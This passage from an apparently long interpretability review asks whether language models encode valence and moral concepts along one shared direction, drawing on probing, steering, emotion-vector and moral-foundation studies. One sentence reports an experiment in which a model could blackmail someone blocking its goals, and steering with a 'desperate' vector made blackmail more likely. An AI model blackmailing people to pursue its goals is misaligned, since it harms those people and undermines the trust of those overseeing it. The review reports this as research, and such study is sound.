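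How well the K-means directions from the film adjectives transferred to adverbs depended on the layer. In a template about a traveller who walks to a destination in some manner, they did no better than chance in the first layer of GPT-2 small, reached 84% in a middle layer, and then got worse again. A failure on thick terms at one layer would therefore be weak evidence against a shared direction until the other layers had been tested.

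### Good news and bad news at different depths

Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, argues that language models process positive and negative valence separately, in different parts of the network.

The experiment used sets of three prompts. One gave good news ("I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today"), one replaced "accepted" with "rejected", and the neutral one only mentioned an email about the program. Venkatesh ran the model on the neutral prompt, copied in activations from the good or bad version one layer at a time, and measured how this changed the model's next-word probabilities. The score was the average log probability of words such as "congratulations" and "happy", minus the average for words such as "okay", "noted" and "sorry". With 100 prompts of each kind, good news had its largest effect 53–66% of the way through the network, and bad news 14–27% of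 the way through. This held in all three models, which had between 1 and 3 billion parameters.

Venkatesh's experiment locates the layers where valence information has its greatest effect, but it doesn't identify the direction that information lies along. It therefore does not establish Venkatesh's conclusion that positive and negative valence are not two ends of a single axis. A model might represent *rejected* as bad in its early layers and represent a contract renewal as good only in later layers, after processing more context, yet still represent both along the same line with opposite signs. Venkatesh also considers the possibility that words such as *rejected* and *failed* are easier to identify from the surface of the text.

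The early peak is also in some doubt. The paper defines the patch effect as the change in the score and selects the layer where the effect is largest. Bad news should lower the score, so the most important layer would have the largest negative change. If the calculation used signed changes, the early peak doesn't mark that layer. The paper elsewhere refers to the magnitude of the effect, which would avoid the problem, but it doesn't make clear which of the two the calculation used.

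The steering results are more consistent with a single axis. Adding the good-news direction to neutral prompts raised the score for 92% to 100% of them, and subtracting it lowered the score for 70% to 84%. But most of the "negative" words in the score, such as *okay*, *noted* and *ordinary*, are closer to neutral, so a lower score might mean only that the model was less likely to produce congratulatory words. When Venkatesh added the bad-news direction, the response was strongly inverted in the Llama model and weak in the two Qwen models.

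The choice between one axis and two is also less clear-cut than it sounds. Suppose a model has a direction p for positive content and a direction n for negative content at the same layer. We can always rewrite them as

y = (p − n)/2 and x = (p + n)/2

so that p = x + y and n = x − y. Here y runs from negative to positive, and x measures whether the text has any valence at all. Tigges and colleagues make this point about their own result, and they did find a direction for valenced words in general. Two one-sided directions and one two-sided direction plus an intensity direction are the same plane in different coordinates. Only if p and n point in exactly opposite directions does x vanish and leave a single line.

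So Venkatesh's result is compatible with an axis with two poles, possibly with a second dimension alongside it. Testing this would require measuring the cosine between the good-news and bad-news directions at the same layer, because Venkatesh extracted them at different layers. For thick terms, the choice of comparison word matters. Comparing *cruel* with a neutral word such as *tall* would mix x with y, and *generous* would then seem to share something evaluative with *cruel* just because both words are loaded. Comparing *cruel* with *kind* would cancel much of x.

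### Sentiment in newer models

Later studies find sentiment or valence directions in larger and more recent models, with some exceptions. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) trains sentiment classifiers on each layer of Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to find where sentiment is easiest to read. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) covers 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. It compares the first principal component of the models' representations of nine short emotional stories and their paraphrases with a behavioural measure of valence. The correlation was above 0.85 in Mistral-7B and all six sizes of Qwen3, and lower in the Llama and Gemma models.

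The same method found nothing above its detection threshold in Pythia, although Pythia is one of the two families in which Tigges and colleagues had found a strong direction. The difference in methods could explain this, because valence is almost the only thing that varies in the film-review template, whereas nine different stories vary in many ways, and in a weak model something else may well be the largest source of variation. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* also reports that its axis is not the only direction with information about sentiment. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for emotion directions, where the first component has a correlation of 0.89 with valence and a combination of several components reaches 0.97.

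The finding that models depend on the direction is harder to replicate than the finding that it exists. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, and built a space of up to seven dimensions from eight emotion directions. A probe given only a text's eight emotion scores could classify tweets as positive or negative with 89% and 91% accuracy in the two models. But removing the space lowered the models' accuracy on tweets by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random spaces did, when the disturbance was the same size. On treebank sentences, the extra drop was under one point and not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

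These losses are far smaller than the 38 points in Pythia, but the older experiment's method favoured a large effect. Tigges and colleagues optimised a direction for its effect on the output and removed it at every layer. Khan and colleagues intervened at a single layer, with directions from text that people had labelled for emotion. The Qwen models may also have sentiment information along other directions that they can use instead. Neither explanation has much evidence yet, so it would be rash to assume that recent models depend on one direction as heavily as Pythia-2.8B did.

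### A shared direction with a large remainder

In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the shared-plus-specific hypothesis. They used GPT-4o to write positive and negative versions of 221 events, such as a restaurant telling customers clearly or badly about a changed reservation time. Each event appears in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences, for a total of 3,536 texts. For each event and style, they subtracted the negative version's activation from the positive version's in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then averaged these differences over the training events to get a shared sentiment direction.

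On new events, the average difference was nearly parallel to the shared direction, with a cosine of 0.95 to 0.98. For individual pairs of texts, however, the shared direction captured only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.41 to 0.55.

Averaging explains how both can be true. If n differences each have a cosine b with the shared direction and their remainders are unrelated, the cosine of their average is

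b / √[b² + (1 − b²)/n]

Each average here covers 33 test events in four styles, so n is 132. With b = 0.45, the formula gives 0.985. We would therefore expect a cosine of 0.95 or more between averages even when about 80% of each individual difference lies outside the shared direction. Such a cosine shows that the pairs have something in common but is very weak evidence of how large the common part is.

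After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could use the remainders to tell which tone or audience a new pair came from more accurately than with shuffled labels, so the remainders were not just noise. They then removed a three-dimensional space for tone or audience from the last-token activations, which left 46% to 64% of the structure they were measuring. Removing random spaces of the same size left essentially all of it.

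The difference between positive and negative text varies systematically between formal and casual writing, but this does not show that sentiment has several dimensions. Much of the variation could come from vocabulary, because formal and casual writers use different words to complain. The rest predicts tone and audience, but Du and colleagues did not test whether it also predicts how positive a new text is. It may therefore be descriptive content that happens to accompany sentiment, with the shared direction representing all the evaluation.

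In their steering experiment, they made tone directions by averaging over positive and negative texts, removed the shared sentiment direction from them, and added them to Llama's activations while it wrote. The tone usually changed as intended, and 150 of 152 outputs kept the positive or negative outcome that the prompt had asked for, which is good evidence that tone can change without sentiment changing. But this experiment doesn't test whether formal and casual sentiment differ in kind either, because the averaging had cancelled most of what was specific to positive or negative texts.

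The result for tone may not hold for thick terms such as *cruel* and *cowardly*, because these words criticise different things, while a formal complaint and a casual one can express the same criticism.

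## Valence among emotion concepts

Emotions are a closer parallel to thick terms than tone is. Grief and fear are both unpleasant, but they differ in kind, as *cruel* and *cowardly* do. Psychologists have also collected pleasantness ratings for many emotion words, which researchers can compare with the words' positions along a direction in a model.

### 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues started from a list of 171 emotion words. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 one-paragraph stories about each emotion on each of 100 topics, and recorded the model's activations on all 205,200 stories. They averaged over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion e is then

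v_e = m_e − m

where m_e is the average over the 1,200 stories about e, and m is the average over all the emotions. Finally, they computed the principal components of activations on emotionally neutral text, kept enough of them to cover 50% of the variance, and removed these from every vector.

The stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics, so the vector for grief should contain little about any particular topic, but it can still reflect events that are common in stories about grief.

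At a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, the first principal component of the 171 vectors accounts for 26% of their variance. It runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that also appear in an older psychological study, positions along this component correlate at 0.81 with people's pleasantness ratings. The second component accounts for 15% of the variance and separates serene, reflective states from angry or playful ones. It correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, which is how intense or activated an emotion is.

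Pleasant and unpleasant emotions lie on opposite sides of the average, so subtracting the average does not hide the component they share. It would if every vector pointed from criticism to praise. The valence component accounts for 26% of the variance, far more than the 0.6% or so that each component would account for if the 171 vectors were equally long and unrelated. The other 74% lies in other components. For vectors of equal length, 26% corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.5 between an emotion and the valence component, ignoring sign.

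Some of the remainder separates emotions of the same sign. Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the vectors into ten clusters, with sadness, grief and melancholy in one and anger, hostility and frustration in another. Arousal probably accounts for part of that separation, but the vectors also contain content specific to each cluster.

These differences affect behaviour. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes an experiment in which the model could blackmail someone who was an obstacle to its goals. Adding the *desperate* vector made blackmail more likely, but adding *sad* or *happy* made it less likely. If only the vectors' valence mattered, *sad* and *desperate* should have had similar effects.

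### Steering preferences with emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors predict what the model prefers. They wrote 64 activities, asked the model to choose between them in pairs, and used the choices to calculate Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings 583. They then measured how strongly each emotion vector was active while the model read each activity. Across the 64 activities, activation of the *blissful* vector correlated with the Elo score at 0.71, and activation of the *hostile* vector at −0.74.

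To test causation, they split the activities in half and added an emotion vector to the activations at the tokens describing one half. The *blissful* vector raised the Elo scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the *hostile* vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of being chosen would be chosen about 77% of the time after a gain of 212 points, and about 15% of the time after a loss of 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with an emotion's vector closely followed that emotion's original correlation with preference (r = 0.85).

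One shared valence axis would explain this pattern if each vector shifted preference in proportion to the valence it contains. But Williams points out that Sofroniew and colleagues steered only with the vectors for specific emotions, never along the first principal component. The *hostile* vector contains much more than unpleasantness. Adding it to the description of an activity could lead the model to treat the activity as aggressive or harmful and reject it for that reason. Many of the low-scoring activities are harmful, so the correlations could also reflect harmfulness rather than valence.

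### Replications in open models

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) is the closest replication. Hollowell generated another 205,200 stories with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran them through the base version of Gemma-2-27B, which is not trained to act as an assistant. The first component explained 26.7% of the variance and correlated at 0.72 with human valence ratings. A model can therefore develop this structure without being trained as an assistant.

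Hollowell also computed emotion vectors from the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them. These vectors already had a valence correlation of 0.48. Part of the valence component must therefore come from the stories' vocabulary, since a story about joy contains cheerful words even if it never names the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected something like this and did not find the geometry particularly surprising.

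*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* uses only nine stories per emotion but varies which model wrote them. Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B each processed stories written by both. The table shows how the first two components correlate with human ratings. Each figure for the last two models comes from the best of many layers, so it is slightly inflated.

| Model | First component and valence | Second component and arousal |
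|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Arousal is less robust than valence. The figures of 0.45 and 0.41 come from stories written by Gemma, and they drop to 0.17 and 0.21 with stories written by Apertus. In Gemma-2-27B, arousal reached 0.67 only with all 171 emotions and only in late layers, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

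The two smaller models also differ in where valence appears. In Apertus-8B, the first component barely correlates with valence until halfway through the network. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation peaks in the first 40% of the layers and then falls sharply, although the overall arrangement of the emotions hardly changes. The model presumably still represents valence, but it is no longer the largest source of variation.

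Even within one model, the valence direction changes from layer to layer. For Apertus-8B on its own stories, the valence directions of any two layers have a cosine of at most 0.49 in absolute value. Some of this difference may be noise from having so few stories, but it is another reason to compare the directions for *wrong* and *cruel* only within one layer.

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) reports a similar organisation by valence and arousal in Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-70B, based on the distances between emotion representations. The result therefore doesn't depend on one way of building emotion vectors.

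The steering results are harder to replicate than the correlations. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (Hong, 2026) repeated the preference experiment in Llama 3.1 8B and found almost the same correlations as in Claude, at 0.70 for *content* and −0.71 for *hostile*. But steering with *content* lowered the average Elo score by 4.6, and steering with *hostile* raised it by 0.7. Across 35 emotions, the relation between correlation and steering effect was very strong but had the wrong sign (r = −0.962).

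According to Hong, the average fell because positive vectors made the model like helpful activities slightly more and unsafe ones much less. Hong attributes the small shifts to Llama's weaker preferences, which produce a narrower range of Elo scores. However, that range is only 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, while the shifts are roughly 50 or more times smaller. Hong also steered at one layer, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues steered across several middle layers. An earlier, smaller run by Hong on the same Llama model gave the expected sign, with a correlation of 0.868. The inversion may therefore depend on the setup, but it shows that a vector can predict preferences well without controlling them in the expected way.

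### A direction from nine short stories

A much smaller set of emotions gives a similar direction. The June 2026 study *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* uses one story for each of nine categories: anger, disgust, fear, sadness, amusement, inspiration, joy, tenderness and neutral. In the fear story, someone walking home at night hears footsteps quicken behind them. In the neutral one, someone waits in line at the post office. The researchers generated 50 paraphrases of each story and averaged the last-token activations for each category. They took the first principal component of the nine averages as the valence direction.

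This method requires no labels for positive and negative text. But the set contains four pleasant emotions, four unpleasant ones and a neutral one, so valence was likely to be the largest difference among them. The component accounts for 41% to 58% of the variance in the 14 models tested. That is higher than the 26% among 171 emotions, partly because there are fewer emotions here. Even if the nine were unrelated, the component would account for 12.5% of the variance.

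To test the direction, the researchers scored film-review sentences by their projection onto it. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. In Qwen3-4B, the nine-story direction reached 0.832. When the researchers replaced the content words in the stories with nonsense words, the AUC fell to about 0.52, so the direction depends on the stories' meaning rather than their sentence structure. The paper also says the direction matches a classifier trained on 5,000 labelled sentences, but it gives two scores for that classifier, 0.837 and 0.951, and only the lower one supports the comparison.

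In August, Radwan's *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reported similar scores of 0.772 for Llama-3-8B and 0.787 for Qwen3-8B. Using the nine emotion words without stories gave 0.50, which is no better than guessing. A study of thick terms might fail for the same reason if it fed a model bare words such as *cruel* and *brave*.

Models agree closely within a family and less closely across families. The June study reports average agreement of 0.995 between the six sizes of Qwen3, 0.939 between Qwen3 and Mistral, and 0.585 between Qwen3 and all the other models. Three older, small models lower the last figure. The models' activation spaces have different numbers of dimensions, so calculating a cosine between their directions would require aligning the spaces first. The figures probably compare how the models score the same texts. If so, they show that different models rank emotional content similarly,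 which they could do even if each model used several directions to represent it.

The same study built directions for 20 other concepts, including fear, envy, shame, sarcasm and decisiveness, again from nine stories each. A direction classified examples of its own concept with an average AUC of 0.97, and examples of other concepts with an average of 0.83. The researchers conclude that the directions are specific to each concept, but 0.83 is well above chance, which suggests that the directions also have much in common. However, for each pair, the researchers kept whichever orientation of the direction scored better, so no score could fall below 0.5. What the directions share also may not be valence, because even the direction for decisiveness averaged 0.78 on other concepts.

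The comparison between happiness and politeness is closer to the question about thick terms, because *polite* describes behaviour and usually praises it. The happiness direction also classified texts as polite or impolite, with an AUC of 0.793. After the researchers removed its component along the politeness direction, that score fell to 0.560, but its score on happiness rose from 0.912 to 0.988. If both directions had worked because of the same valence component, removing the overlap should have lowered the happiness score. This is only one pair of concepts, tested on generated text, but it counts against the idea that everything positive in *happy* and *polite* lies along one direction.

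### Removing the direction and fitting a new probe

The most important result on whether there is only one shared valence direction comes from the June study. It trained a linear probe to classify film-review sentences from the full activations of Qwen3-4B, and the probe reached an AUC of 0.909. The study then removed the nine-story direction from the activations and trained a new probe, which reached 0.907.

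Removing the nine-story direction caused a larger loss than removing random directions, so that direction contains sentiment information. But the loss was only about half a percent of the probe's advantage over guessing, so almost all the information a linear probe needs to tell positive from negative reviews is available elsewhere in the activations.

This doesn't yet mean that the model has several kinds of evaluation. Suppose sentiment really lay along a single direction u, and the nine-story direction v was an imperfect estimate of it, with a cosine of c. Removing v leaves a part of u with length

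√(1 − c²)

If c is 0.8, the part that remains has length 0.6. A new probe can weight that part more heavily and recover nearly the same scores, as long as there isn't too much noise. So an AUC of 0.907 is compatible with one true direction, estimated only roughly from nine stories.

The result also fits a model that stores the same evaluation redundantly along many directions, or one that represents different reasons for liking or disliking a film separately. The new probe might also rely on descriptive clues, such as mentions of a slow plot, rather than evaluation.

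To help separate these possibilities, researchers could repeat the procedure, removing each new probe's direction and training another probe until accuracy fell to chance. If that took only a few rounds, "one direction" would be a reasonable simplification. If it took dozens, researchers would have to find out whether the extra directions were evaluative or descriptive.

In Radwan's August experiments, removing the nine-story direction at every layer reduced the probe's accuracy on film reviews by 5.5 percentage points in Llama-3-8B, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B, where accuracy fell close to chance. Removing random directions reduced it by less than one point on average. These results seem to contradict the previous ones because Radwan did not retrain the probe. A probe fitted to the original activations depends partly on the nine-story direction, so it can fail after the removal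 even if the information is still available along other directions.

The largest drop may also overstate how much information the old probe lost. Removing a direction sets every projection along it to zero, which can shift all of a probe's scores by a similar amount. If the shift puts most sentences on the same side of the threshold between positive and negative, accuracy falls to about 50% even when the probe still ranks the sentences in the right order. AUC doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the ranking.

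Radwan's test also measures the output of a probe attached to the model, not the model's own answers, so it can't show how much the model relies on the direction. The steering results are mixed on that point. Adding the direction changed the sentiment of text generated by Llama and Mistral models, with rank correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.45 between steering strength and sentiment, but had no significant effect in Qwen and Gemma models.

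The evidence indicates that valence is usually the largest single source of variation among emotions, but that no single direction contains all the information about positive and negative content.

### Whether the component works like valence

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method behind the emotion vectors cannot distinguish an emotion from the situations that usually go with it, so the vectors may not represent emotions. A *desperate* vector might instead represent having few options left, which would also explain why adding it makes blackmail more likely.

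Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that details of the stories may partly confound their vectors. In one of their examples, a user writes that they feel great because a large dose of Tylenol has taken away all their pain. When the dose changes from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the *terrified* vector becomes more active in late layers, although the user expresses only pleasure. The vector seems to reflect the danger rather than the user's feelings. A vector for *cruel* derived from stories about cruelty would be confounded in the same way.

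Williams asks instead whether these directions play the role that pleasantness and unpleasantness play in people and animals. The states meet some minimal conditions for this, since they have a positive and a negative end, vary in intensity, and respond consistently to what the model reads, without anyone asking the model how it feels. But beliefs about what is good or bad could meet the same conditions.

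Unpleasantness also motivates people and animals to stop or avoid something, but Williams thinks the emotion-vector experiments barely test for this. Many theorists think valence provides a common scale for comparing very different options. Valence also biases attention and memory, so people in a bad mood recall more bad events. A person's pain is their own, whereas Claude uses the same emotion vectors for itself, the user and characters in a story. Williams concludes that the evidence is far from settling the question.

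Sofroniew and colleagues had already conceded part of this, presenting their results as evidence that models represent emotion concepts, not that models feel emotions. They still find the term "functional emotions" useful because they think the distinction may not matter for understanding what the model does. Williams disagrees, because a model that acts out a character's fear might become dangerous in different situations and need different remedies from a model with its own state that works like fear.

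Most of this dispute does not affect thick terms. Williams mentions that psychologists distinguish affective valence, which is an experience of pleasantness or unpleasantness, from semantic valence, which is stored knowledge that something is good or bad. A model needs only semantic valence to represent *cruel* as a criticism. The critique matters more for claims that a valence direction reflects the model's own approval or preference.

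Williams also describes an experiment in which Han and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model to move through a maze where one symbol brought a reward and another a penalty. They found a direction that tracks how well the model is doing at its task. Steering the model toward the penalty end of this direction makes it doubt its answers and refuse more requests. Doing well and feeling pleasant are both positive in some sense, but this direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the first principal component of the emotion vectors, so the two valence-like directions are nearly orthogonal in this model.

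### From emotions to thick terms

The geometry of the emotion vectors fits the shared-plus-specific hypothesis, and thick terms could have the same structure. But grief and fear could involve the same unpleasantness and differ only in their descriptive content, since grief is about loss and fear is about danger.

An emotion vector is an average over whole stories that mostly don't contain the emotion word, whereas the question about thick terms concerns the word itself. Hollowell looked for the point in ordinary documents where each vector was most active. Even when a document contained the emotion's name, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. A vector from stories about cruel acts might therefore reveal little about the activation at *cruel*.

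The most serious obstacle is that the pleasantness of an emotion is not a moral evaluation of the person who has it. Guilt is unpleasant, but someone who feels guilty after hurting a friend may be a better person than someone who feels nothing, and a bully can be cheerful. Emotion words could still help to separate the two kinds of evaluation, because some of them are also thick terms. *Spiteful* and *sad* both name negative emotions, but only calling someone *spiteful* criticises them. A low position on the first component would not be enough to make a word a criticism, since *grieving* would presumably also be low, and saying that someone is grieving does not criticise them. Researchers could match emotion words for their position on the first component and test whether another direction separates the critical words from the rest. They could then use new words to check that this direction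 doesn't just track hostility.

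## Probes for several moral concepts compared

Moral concepts are closer to thick terms than emotions are, because calling an act disloyal or unfair criticises the person who did it. Researchers have found directions for several moral concepts in the same model and compared them. How much the directions share depends heavily on which texts the researchers contrast with moral ones. The shared part may represent whether a text is about morality, rather than whether an act is good or bad.

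### Moral foundations as families of thick terms

Moral Foundations Theory, developed by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others, holds that moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns, called foundations. Each foundation pairs a virtue with a vice. The usual five are care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion and sanctity/degradation, and some versions add liberty/oppression.

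Each foundation covers a family of thick terms. *Kind* and *cruel* belong to care, *steadfast* and *treacherous* to loyalty, and *dutiful* and *insolent* to authority. The words in a family share roughly the same subject matter, and the two poles of the foundation correspond to praise and criticism. The fit is imperfect, because *brave* has no obvious place in the scheme and a direction for care can't show how *cruel* differs from *callous*. But if thick terms have evaluative components of their own, some of the differences between those components should show up between families.

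Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray defend a rival theory, on which all moral judgement is based on perceived harm. They disagree with Haidt and Graham about what makes people judge an act wrong, which is a separate question from whether all wrong acts are bad in the same sense. Betrayal could be wrong without harming anyone and still be bad in exactly the same sense as cruelty, as Elstein and Hurka would expect. So evidence that a model represents several foundations is not by itself evidence that it represents several kinds of badness.

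### A single moral direction in BERT

The best-known early result supported a single direction. In a 2022 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues computed BERT embeddings for short phrases about actions that people generally should or shouldn't do. They called the first principal component of these embeddings the moral direction. Positions along it agreed well with people's ratings of the actions, and the researchers used it to make another language model produce less toxic text.

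This shows that BERT's embeddings contain something like a scale from dos to don'ts, but not that the model's moral representations consist only of that scale. The actions varied mainly in how acceptable they were, so acceptability was likely to dominate the first component, and the method discards whatever distinguishes a lie from an assault. The researchers also put the actions into questions that call for a thin verdict, such as whether one should do them. These questions may bring out a thin scale even in a model that represents the acts themselves in thicker terms.

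### Six probes on OLMo models

Reblitz-Richardson fitted a separate direction for each of the six foundations, mainly in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2. The sentences come from a dataset that *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) had used to study how moral representations develop during training. For each foundation, it has 40 pairs of a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length and structure, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The two sentences differ in a single morally loaded word, which is often a thick term, so the dataset bears unusually directly on the question about *cruel* and *wrong*.

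For each foundation, a linear probe learned from 32 of the pairs to separate moral from neutral sentences, using activations averaged over the whole sentence. The probe's weights give the foundation's direction. All six probes reached 100% accuracy on the held-out pairs in at least one layer. This is a weak result because there were only 16 test sentences per foundation, and a classifier that just counts words gets 86% on the full dataset.

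In layer 7, the directions for different moral concepts have an average pairwise cosine of 0.26, ranging from 0.19 (care and authority) to 0.33 (loyalty and authority). If one common component accounts for all of this similarity, each direction has a cosine of about √0.26 = 0.51 with that component. This favours a shared component plus concept-specific ones over a single axis or fully separate components, provided that the shared component is evaluative.

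The values are also too even for two unrelated families of evaluation. Moral Foundations Theory predicts two groups, with care, fairness and liberty in one and loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other, but Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of them. That test had little power because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, which makes the lowest possible p-value 0.10. The observed p-values were 0.40 or higher.

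The true cosine is probably higher than 0.26, because each direction comes from only 32 pairs in a space of 2,048 dimensions. When Reblitz-Richardson refitted the layer-7 directions on resampled pairs, the new directions had an average cosine of about 0.82 with the originals. If the originals also have a cosine of about 0.82 with the true directions, and their errors are unrelated, the corrected cosine is 0.26/0.82², or about 0.39. The real errors could be larger, since every resample draws on the same 32 pairs.

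The choice of method matters more here than it did for film reviews, where the difference in means and the probe weights were nearly identical. For the foundations, the cosine between them is only about 0.7. In the first layer, the average cosine between foundations is 0.22 with probe weights and 0.41 with differences in means. So the common component makes up between a fifth and two-fifths of each direction, depending on the method, and there is no single correct figure.

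### Is the common component moral?

Any six probes that separate loaded text from neutral text might point in somewhat similar directions. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The average cosine between them was 0.013, about a twentieth of the average for the moral probes, although each probe detected its own concept perfectly in at least one layer.

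Reblitz-Richardson also showed that a common component can easily arise by accident. In the experiments above, each loaded sentence is paired with its own neutral counterpart. Comparing all six non-moral concepts with one pool of 40 neutral sentences instead added whatever was peculiar to those sentences to all six directions, and raised the average cosine from 0.013 to 0.53, twice the figure for the moral concepts.

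The low value for the non-moral probes shows that the method doesn't force directions to be similar. But tense, topic and grammaticality have little to do with each other, while the moral foundations all concern how people treat one another or their communities. A stricter comparison would use six related non-moral concepts, such as six kinds of physical danger. If the probes for those concepts also had cosines of around 0.26, the similarity found among the moral probes would not be specific to morality.

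Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that moral sentences are usually emotionally charged, so the common component might represent emotional content in general. The non-moral set includes only one sentiment probe, which isn't enough to test whether several kinds of emotional text share a component. Reblitz-Richardson proposes building a set of probes for non-moral emotional content, each with matched neutral twins, but leaves the experiment for later. It would also be useful to know the cosine between the sentiment direction and each of the six moral ones. If sentiment were close to all six, the common component could be the valence direction from the film-review experiments.

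### How far the result generalises

The average cosine is similar in two other models from Ai2. It lies between 0.19 and 0.24 across the layers of OLMo-2 7B, and between 0.22 and 0.29 in OLMoE, which routes each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks. All three models were trained on comparable text, so it is unclear whether models from other developers would have similar averages.

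The transfer to other sentences is less convincing. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the directions in OLMo-2 7B using five scenarios per foundation from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which psychologists had written and tested on people. Average cosines between foundations now ranged from 0.42 to 0.62. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the increase to the small sample, but independent noise in small samples should lower cosines. The increase more likely arose because this analysis compared every foundation with the same neutral baseline, the design that produced a cosine of 0.53 for unrelated concepts.

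The two datasets also give dissimilar directions for individual foundations. The care direction from the vignettes has a cosine of 0.19 with the care direction from the original sentences, and the two authority directions have a cosine of 0.07. So directions for the same foundation from different datasets are less alike than directions for different foundations from one dataset. Some of this is because five vignettes give a noisy estimate. But part of what the six directions share may be specific to how the original sentences were written, since Claude generated those sentences from hand-written examples.

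Another experiment suggests that the parts specific to each foundation are more than noise. Reblitz-Richardson fitted 15 further directions to dilemmas that set two foundations against each other, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. On average, 11.8% of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane of its own two foundations, compared with 4.4% for planes of foundations it didn't involve. Both kinds of plane contain the common component, so the difference must come from the specific parts. These parts are small, and they could be descriptive rather than evaluative, since a dilemma about loyalty and a sentence about betrayal both mention groups and friends.

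### The cosine during training

Ai2 publishes checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B from early in training, so Reblitz-Richardson could track how the cosines changed during training. The table gives averages over the ten layers with the most stable directions.

| Training step | Average cosine between foundations | Average probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
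| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as two phases: the model first develops a common moral component, then slowly differentiates the foundations. However, a probe that performs at chance has an essentially random direction, and random directions have cosines near zero, so some of the increase in the first phase may reflect better estimates of the directions rather than a change in how the foundations relate. Better estimates don't explain the later decline, because accuracy was flat by then, but the decline is small and comes from a single training run.

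If the decline is real, the model comes to distinguish thick moral concepts from one another more sharply after it has learned to distinguish moral language from other language. Future work could test whether *cruel* and *treacherous* also start out close together and then separate.

### Five foundations in 14 models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, by Chenxiao Yu, Bowen Yi and colleagues, reaches a more pluralist conclusion. The first version, from January 2026, covered two models. A later revision covers 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Seven are base models, and the other seven are their instruction-tuned versions.

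The researchers also started from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which describe people violating a moral foundation, and used GPT-5-mini to expand them to about 200 per foundation. They added a sixth category, Social Norms, for behaviour that breaks a convention without being immoral. The vector for a foundation is a difference in means at the last token of each vignette. Depending on the analysis, they subtracted either the average for the other foundations or the average for Social Norms.

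They tested the vectors from the Social Norms contrast on ordinary writing by projecting onto them Reddit comments that people had labelled by moral foundation. In all seven base models, comments about each foundation scored higher on its vector than non-moral comments did, so the models had learned these distinctions before any instruction training. But the differences were modest, with the median AUC across the base models ranging from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority, where 0.5 is guessing. These figures come from the layer with the greatest separation, and in about a third of the layers of the base Llama-3.1-8B, the non-moral comments scored higher.

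Instruction training strengthened the separation for care in Llama-3.1-8B but weakened it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. It also made the Llama models much more consistent across layers, reducing the share of reversed layers from 33% to 4% in the 8B model.

The researchers then broke the vectors down with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. For each foundation, the researchers found the ten features most closely aligned with its vector and had GPT-5.1 describe the web text that activated them most strongly. In one Llama model, the care features included one for physical suffering and one for emotional distress. The authority features included ones for government regulation and hierarchical roles, and two sanctity features concerned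 the religious education of Christian children.

Nearly all of these descriptions are of subject matter. A text about government regulation, for example, may approve of it, oppose it or do neither. Judging by these features, most of what distinguishes one foundation from another in a model looks descriptive. This doesn't rule out specific evaluative components, because the researchers asked for a neutral description first and had no reason to look for differences in evaluation.

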